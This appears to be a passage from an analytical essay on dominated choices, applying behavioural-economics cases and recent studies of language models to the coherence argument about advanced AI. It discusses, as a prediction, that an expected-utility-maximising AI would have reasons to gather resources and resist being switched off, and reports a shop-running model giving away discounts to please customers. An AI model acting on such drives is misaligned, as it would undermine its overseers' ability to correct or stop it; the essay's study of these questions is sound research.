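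If only money and total hours count, this is a dominated result. It is also a clear example of narrow bracketing, with each day in its own bracket. Spreading the hours evenly should also make the work less tiring. But the driver may have aims that depend on the day. Busy days might be more exhausting per hour, or the driver might need a certain amount of cash by evening. Camerer and colleagues also mentioned self-control. A driver with a weekly target can go home early and promise to make it up tomorrow, which is much harder to do with a daily target. A driver who would give in to that temptation may therefore earn more with a daily target.

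The driver also has to know which kind of day it is. A good morning doesn't guarantee an equally good afternoon, and stopping early isn't a mistake if there will soon be few customers.

The economist Henry Farber has questioned whether the pattern exists. Hourly earnings are a day's income divided by its hours, so if a driver's records overstate the hours, the day looks both long and badly paid. This error creates the pattern even if drivers have no targets. Camerer and colleagues tried to avoid it by using what other drivers earned on the same day. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber looked instead at the decision to stop after each trip, and found that it depended mainly on how long the driver had been working and much less on how much they had earned. Farber's *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain and Other Labor Supply Lessons from Cab Drivers* (2015) used electronic records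 of the city's taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. It found that drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, whether or not they could have predicted the higher earnings.

That evidence comes from much larger samples than the original ones, and from machine records instead of handwritten sheets. It suggests that most drivers probably don't have a daily income target, although some may.

### The cases sorted

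The verdicts below assume that people prefer more money to less. The last column gives the aim that would remove the dominance, or the reason there is no dominance.

| Case | Verdict | What could change it, or why nothing is dominated |
|---|---|---|
| A and D, chosen in two decisions | Dominated | Wanting to avoid regret over the first decision |
| A and D in the survey's second example, chosen from a list | Dominated, but not through bracketing | An implausibly strong dislike of disappointment |
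| Tokens divided on two sheets | Dominated state by state | A dislike of extreme choices, which explains few cases |
| Imaginary fruit with a known cash value | Dominated | Nothing, since only the cash counted |
| Staking less when results come every round | Merely suboptimal at most | A smaller stake has a better worst case |
| Extra work accepted too cheaply | Merely suboptimal | The worker also earns more |
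| Paying down the cheaper card | Very probably dominated | Keeping room under one card's limit |
| Savings held beside card debt | Dominated only if ready cash has no value | Insurance against losing credit; self-control |
| Unclaimed pension match, over 59½ | Very probably dominated | An extreme dislike of paperwork |
| Unclaimed pension match, younger workers | Often merely suboptimal | Needing the money before retirement |
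| Taxi drivers with a daily target | Disputed, and probably rare | Tiring busy days, cash needed that evening, self-control |
| Inconsistent grocery purchases | Dominated if tastes stayed the same | Tastes that changed between purchases |

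## Which kind of loss do AI systems show?

The coherence argument about advanced AI has three steps:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to dominated results.
2. A very capable AI will avoid dominated results, because it or its developers will notice the waste and remove it.
3. So a very capable AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Yudkowsky's Arbital essay on coherent decisions is probably the best-known one. The conclusion matters because a system that maximises expected utility over states of the world usually has reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, whatever its goals. The dispute over coherence theorems concerns the first step. The second step is a prediction about AI systems, so we can compare it with how current ones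 behave.

The usual examples don't help with that. In the Arbital essay, someone prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, make two more swaps for free, and end up with a mushroom slice and one penny less. A similar example has a traveller who would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, in Berkeley than San Jose, and in San Jose than San Francisco, and who spends a lot on taxis. Both results are dominated because the person who made up the story also made up the preferences, the offers and the prices. With a real system, we have to check each of these:

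- Did anyone combine the choices into one result?
- Was a better combination available, and could the system have known about it?
- Do we know what the system was aiming at, apart from the choices themselves?
- Did the system make trades, or only answer questions?

### Forecasts that a trader could beat

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, came closest to finding a Dutch book. They asked language models for the probabilities of related events in separate queries. For example, a model might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning. The researchers calculated the profit a trader could guarantee from such a pair of answers.

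They treated each probability as a price set by an automated market maker. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q earns log q − log p dollars if the event happens and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Here the trader does best by moving the 50% to about 45% and the 60% to about 55%, so that the two add up to 100%. The trader then makes about one cent whoever wins the election.

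Paleka and colleagues counted a set of answers as inconsistent only if the sure profit was at least one cent, because a model's answers vary a little from run to run. The person who was 51% confident of rain and 51% confident of no rain would have passed, since a trader could make only 0.04 cents from them. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on 58% of pairs made up of a prediction-market question and its opposite, and on 56% of pairs that asked the same market question in different words. Across ten kinds of check and two sets of questions, the failure rate ranged from 18% to 66%.

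No one placed any bets, but the answers were also dominated in another way. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better.

| Answers | Total score if the candidate wins | Total score if the candidate loses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to win, 60% not to win | 0.610 | 0.410 |
| 45% to win, 55% not to win | 0.605 | 0.405 |

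The second pair of answers is better either way. The researchers asked for accurate forecasts, so the aim doesn't depend on the model's tastes. But the model couldn't see its first answer when it gave the second, so it was more like two people who each answer one question than a bettor who buys two tickets. Even so, a model with a settled opinion about the election would have given consistent answers.

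The researchers then tried to remove the inconsistency. They had a forecaster based on GPT-4o mini ask itself related questions before it answered, and adjusted its answers until no sure profit remained. It became more consistent on the kinds of check they used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably improve on other kinds or become more accurate. One reason may be that, in the table, making the two answers consistent improves the score by only 0.005, about 1%, while knowing the winner in advance could bring it close to zero.

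A forecaster that answered 50% to every question would be useless but would pass seven of the ten checks, so on those seven its failure would be merely suboptimal. Still, the more consistent models were usually more accurate. The correlation between a model's average sure loss and its average forecasting error was 0.62 for the market questions and 0.49 for questions based on news articles, though it was negative for some checks on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the link to stronger models being better at both consistency and forecasting.

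### Preferences that go in circles

A money pump exploits circular preferences, and several groups have looked for such preferences in language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The largest models' choices formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

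That may still leave many cycles, because 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean about 20,000 cycles, and a trader needs only one. However, the model is probably nearly indifferent between the outcomes in many of these cycles, so it might not pay much to swap them.

The rate also seems to fall as models become more capable. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle across 20 models choosing among Quora questions. Some models tend to pick an option because of its position in the list, which can create cycles by itself. Without the six models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant.

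Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found less coherent preferences in seven open-weight models. They asked about every pair in sets of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. Chawla and colleagues show that random noise around one fixed ranking can't explain cycles like this, even when the wording and the order of the options stay the same.

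In many cases, a mixture of several consistent rankings fits the answers better. If a model picks at random, with equal chances, from the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. This is the voting paradox, in which a group can have circular preferences when none of its members do.

Whether a trader could exploit such a model depends on how long the model keeps one ranking. If it picks a new ranking for every offer, a trader who gives it B and then offers to swap for A, then C, then B again, each for a small fee, will collect all three fees 8 times in 27. If it keeps one ranking for a whole conversation, the trader can't take it round the cycle. Chawla and colleagues started a new conversation for each query, so we can't tell from their results which is true. Even a model that is consistent within each conversation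 could waste the money of a user who runs many conversations on one account, since one copy might pay to reverse a trade that another has just paid for.

The researchers inferred the models' rankings from their choices, so these experiments don't give independent evidence of the models' aims. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single fitted ranking correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models, but that these preferences didn't carry over into incentives for behaviour. If a model won't work for the outcomes it ranks highly, it isn't clear that it loses anything when a trader takes them away.

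When a model acts for someone else, that person can bear the loss. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. If a model thinks someone would pay $30 for a toaster and $50 for a kettle, it should also think they would pay $20 to exchange the toaster for the kettle. Ford and colleagues found that no single set of values could reproduce the models' answers.

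Suppose the model's answer for the exchange is $35. An agent that follows these estimates could buy the toaster for $30, pay $35 to exchange it, and sell the kettle for $50. The person would then have neither appliance and $15 less than if they had refused every offer. This would be a money pump if the agent knew all the offers in advance. But Ford and colleagues collected judgements rather than trades, and an agent that kept track of what it had spent could avoid the loss without better estimates.

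### Incoherence as scatter

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "incoherence" for something quite different. The researchers ran models at least 30 times on the same question or programming task and split their errors into bias and variance. Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the target, and variance is how much its answers scatter. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

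For example, suppose the right answer is 100. One model always answers 90, so its squared error is 100, all of it bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. Another answers 95 half the time and 105 half the time, so its squared error is 25, all of it variance, and its error-incoherence is 1. The second model has the highest possible error-incoherence, but its answers are always closer to the target. A customer who went round the pizza cycle the same way every day would have an error-incoherence of 0 if the target were to keep the penny. So we can't use this measure to determine whether a model is open to dominated results.

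Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, this share fell with model size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones. The researchers expect advanced AI systems' failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This challenges the third step of the coherence argument, which predicts behaviour that fits a stable goal.

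Scatter is a loss by the developers' standard, and it is usually merely suboptimal, since a model can't just choose to give its best answer. But there is one case in which it comes close to dominance. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 50% in one run and 90% in another. If we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, where less negative is better, averaging the two forecasts beats using one of them at random:

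| | Average score of the two forecasts | Score of their average, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| The event doesn't happen | −1.50 | −1.20 |

With this scoring, averaging is never worse than picking one forecast at random, and is better whenever the forecasts differ. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to science questions and found that the variance shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers. If extra runs were free, using a single run would be dominated, at least for someone who cares about the average score. They aren't free, so a developer who also cares about computing costs can reasonably stop at one. Hägele and colleagues also point out that a system acting in the world often can't take back an action and try again.

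### Gambles that nobody adds up

Nobody seems to have published the obvious test of the second step, which is to give a current model the two decisions about gambles A to D, tell it that the payoffs will be added together, and see whether it chooses A and D.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes a question labelled "narrow framing", but it can't produce a dominated total. The model is about to buy a jacket and a calculator, and a five-minute drive would save $5 on the calculator, which is priced at $15 in one scenario and $125 in the other. People tend to make the trip only for the $15 calculator. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the same answers as people in all 100 runs, and GPT-4 did so in 81.

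The experimenters instruct the model to treat the scenarios as completely separate, so a model that added them up would be disobeying. If we add them up anyway, the model has driven for five minutes and saved $5, the same result as driving only for the expensive calculator. To make one choice worse than the other, the experimenters would have had to offer, say, $6 off the expensive calculator. A model that drove only for the cheap one would then have given up a dollar for the same drive.

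Their question about gains and losses has the same limitation. It offers a choice between a sure $500 and an even chance of $1,000, and then between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always took the sure gain and the risky loss, as most people do. Leaving out the money the model already has in each scenario, these choices together give an equal chance of gaining or losing $500, and so do the opposite choices. If the sure gain had been $490, the models' choices would have been $10 worse than the opposite ones, but we don't know whether the models would still have made them.

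Some newer models do show the attitude that leads people to A and D. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) described the same risks as what would be saved or what would be lost. When the models had no further information, the share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower with the loss wording. The gap shrank in most models when they could read more about the options first. All six models answered without a separate reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, which found that conversational models were sensitive to the wording while reasoning models were not.

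A model that picks the option with the highest average in each decision is a risk-neutral narrow bracketer, so it can't end up with a dominated total. A model that comes close to this is partly protected. If one combination dominates another by ten pence, its average is at least ten pence higher. So if a model never gives up more than a penny of average value in a decision, ten decisions can't leave it with a total that another combination dominates by more than ten pence.

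Some models are quite close. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, with gains and losses of up to £12.

| Model | Gambled when the gamble's average was higher | Gambled when it was lower |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and two GPT-5 models | 94% to 99.9% | 0.2% to 10% |
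| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% |

The ninth model, GPT-4o mini, took the gamble more than half the time even when the gamble's average payoff was lower than the sure amount. When the two were equal, most models preferred the sure amount. They also gave losses little of the extra weight that people do. The highest estimate was that a lost pound counted as much as 1.59 gained pounds, compared with about two for people.

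A model that chose this way in the original experiment would end up with the dominating pair. It would pick B, which has a higher average than A, and the sure loss C, which has the same average as D. But B's average is only ten pence higher than A's, and a model that follows averages when the gap is large may not do so when it is this small.

Models are more cautious on other tasks. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. A typical choice was between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. Every model was risk-averse, but the degree varied by developer. The models had to answer with a single token, a unit of text such as a letter, so they couldn't calculate anything first.

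These models almost always ranked investments consistently and rejected any that was clearly worse than another on the menu. But moving an investment to a different position could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third investment that nobody should want. Ke and Zhang prove that someone who is more cautious in one bracket than in another can end up with a dominated total, even when the risks are independent. The same could happen to a model whose caution depends on how the menu is laid out.

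The two kinds of loss are easiest to tell apart in a test from *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, guessed the colour of the box that hid a coin, and decided how much of their score to bet. Betting on the rarer colour is a dominated choice, because the same bet on the more common colour has a better chance of winning. The five models almost never made this mistake, while human players often did, especially when the boxes were split six to four.

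Dominance doesn't settle how much to bet, since a small bet loses less when the guess is wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the split and scored best. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet under 30% and scored lower than the people did, although it nearly always picked the right colour. If the only aim was a high average score, its bets were suboptimal but not dominated.

### Systems that trade

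All these experiments collected answers or points. In Project Vend (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers, mostly Anthropic employees. Its instructions were to make a profit, and all its sales and purchases went through one account, so the gains and losses from its choices actually accumulated.

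The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it set prices without looking up what they had cost. It also gave customers discount codes, announced that it would stop, and went back to offering them within days.

If only profit counts, each of these is dominated. By refusing the $100 offer, the model gave up as much as $85. Selling the cubes left the shop worse off than refusing the sale would have, as in a money pump, but the model didn't know what they cost. It could have checked, so the loss was due to carelessness and is little evidence about its preferences. The discounts are harder to classify. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If pleasing customers was one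 of its aims, it got something for the money, and the discounts may have been merely suboptimal.

Telling these apart would take the kind of test described in the earlier section on aims. For instance, the experimenters could give the model a cheaper way to please a customer than a discount and see whether it switches. Anthropic later ran a second phase with newer models and stricter procedures, and the shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. That fits the idea that obvious waste gets removed, but some of the improvement came from the procedures.

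Dominance is harder to establish in work that people grade by quality. If a model writes a research report that misses the main finding, that is a loss by the grader's standard. But the report might be shorter or quicker to produce than a good one, so we can't call it dominated without knowing that only quality mattered.

| Case | Were the choices combined? | Was a better result available and known? | Were the aims fixed separately? | Did the system trade? | Kind of loss |
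|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent forecasts | Only by the researchers | Available, but the model saw one question at a time | Yes, accuracy | No | Dominated when scored together |
| Preference cycles | No | No offers to compare | No | No | None yet; open to a money pump if it traded on them |
| Inconsistent estimates of what a person would pay | No | No offers to compare | Partly, the person's wishes | No | None yet; the person could lose money |
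| Scatter between runs | No | Only by paying for more runs | Yes, the developers' target | No | Merely suboptimal, unless extra runs are free |
| Jacket and calculator | No | No, the opposite choices tie | No | No | Not dominated |
| Small bets on the likelier colour | Yes, in the total score | Yes, on average | Yes, the score | Points only | Merely suboptimal |
| Anthropic's shop | Yes | Yes, though the model didn't always check | Partly | Yes | Dominated if only profit counts |

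### Does training remove dominated results first?

Grace's essay on coherence makes a more modest claim than the three-step argument. Grace argues that an incoherent system with at least some goals wastes things it values, so it has a reason to become more coherent, and people who build or use it have a reason to help. This pressure could be weak or slow, or other pressures could oppose it, so the system may never become fully coherent.

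Hägele and colleagues, by contrast, argue that we shouldn't expect AI systems to optimise one fixed goal without a lot of effort, because only a tiny share of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to doing that. They are probably right that it won't happen by accident. But developers put a great deal of effort into training, and Grace's argument is about which way that effort pushes the systems.

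Training might push hardest against dominated outcomes, because any sensible scoring method gives a lower score to an option that is worse in some respect and better in none. By contrast, a cautious trainer would reward an agent for refusing Samuelson's bet and a bold one would punish it, so training by many people with different attitudes to risk might never settle whether the agent takes the bet.

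The evidence from single choices fits this. The models in the box game got the colour right well before they agreed on how much to bet, and the models choosing investments rejected the clearly worse ones while still differing over risk. Bini and colleagues found a similar split between older and newer models. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of their ten questions about beliefs correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. One of the ten questions tests whether someone thinks two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone, a mistake a bookie could exploit. On questions about preferences, which often have no answer that everyone would accept, the newer and larger models gave more human-like answers, including some that violate expected utility theory.

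But training responds to how large a loss is and how often it comes up, and dominance affects neither. On average, choosing A and D loses ten pence, while refusing Samuelson's bet a hundred times forgoes $5,000. An AI trained to make as much money as possible would probably stop refusing the bets long before it stopped choosing A and D. If it learned to pick the option with the highest average payoff every time, it would stop choosing dominated gambles as a side effect.

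More importantly, training mostly scores one answer or one task at a time. Each answer in a dominated combination can look fine, so nobody marks the combination down unless they add up the results. Training can even cause the problem. Suppose developers reward a model with the square root of what it earns in each decision, perhaps to discourage wild risks. In the earlier square-root example, a perfectly trained model would then choose the dominated pair every time and give up £22. Rewarding it for the square root of its total earnings would fix this.

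The pressure Grace describes probably removes dominated options early when a better option is on the same menu. It is less likely to remove dominated combinations of choices across separate tasks, unless someone scores the tasks together, for example by a shop's bank balance.

### What a clean record would show

If a future model shows no dominated results across hundreds of test choices, the reason may be that few of those choices could have produced one. In the square-root example, only about 3% of randomly priced pairs would have led the person to a dominated result, so a test with 20 such pairs would miss the problem more than half the time. It is better to set the prices deliberately, as Ellis and Freeman did when they caught nearly all of their students.

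A model could also avoid losses by doing very little. One that refuses every trade can't fall into a money pump, and one that always takes the sure amount never loses a gamble, but neither has to maximise expected utility in any interesting sense. Avoiding losses is better evidence of maximising expected utility if the model also earns a lot, because then it must have accepted good offers and turned down bad ones.

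Even a model that earns a lot might have incomplete preferences and follow a policy like Thornley's, under which it never takes an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An observer would see no dominated outcomes and might conclude that the model was maximizing a single utility function. To test that conclusion, they would have to look for preferential gaps by checking whether a small improvement to one option is enough to decide the model's choice.

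Even if the model does maximise expected utility in these tests, choosing the highest average payoff in a series of small gambles only shows how it handles money in an experiment. We would still need to find out whether it has goals for the world outside the experiment, since those are the goals that would give it a reason to gather resources or resist being switched off.

Dominated results in today's models don't refute the argument either, because it concerns much more capable systems. Losses that persisted as models improved would count against the second step if someone was scoring the results together and the losses were large enough to matter.
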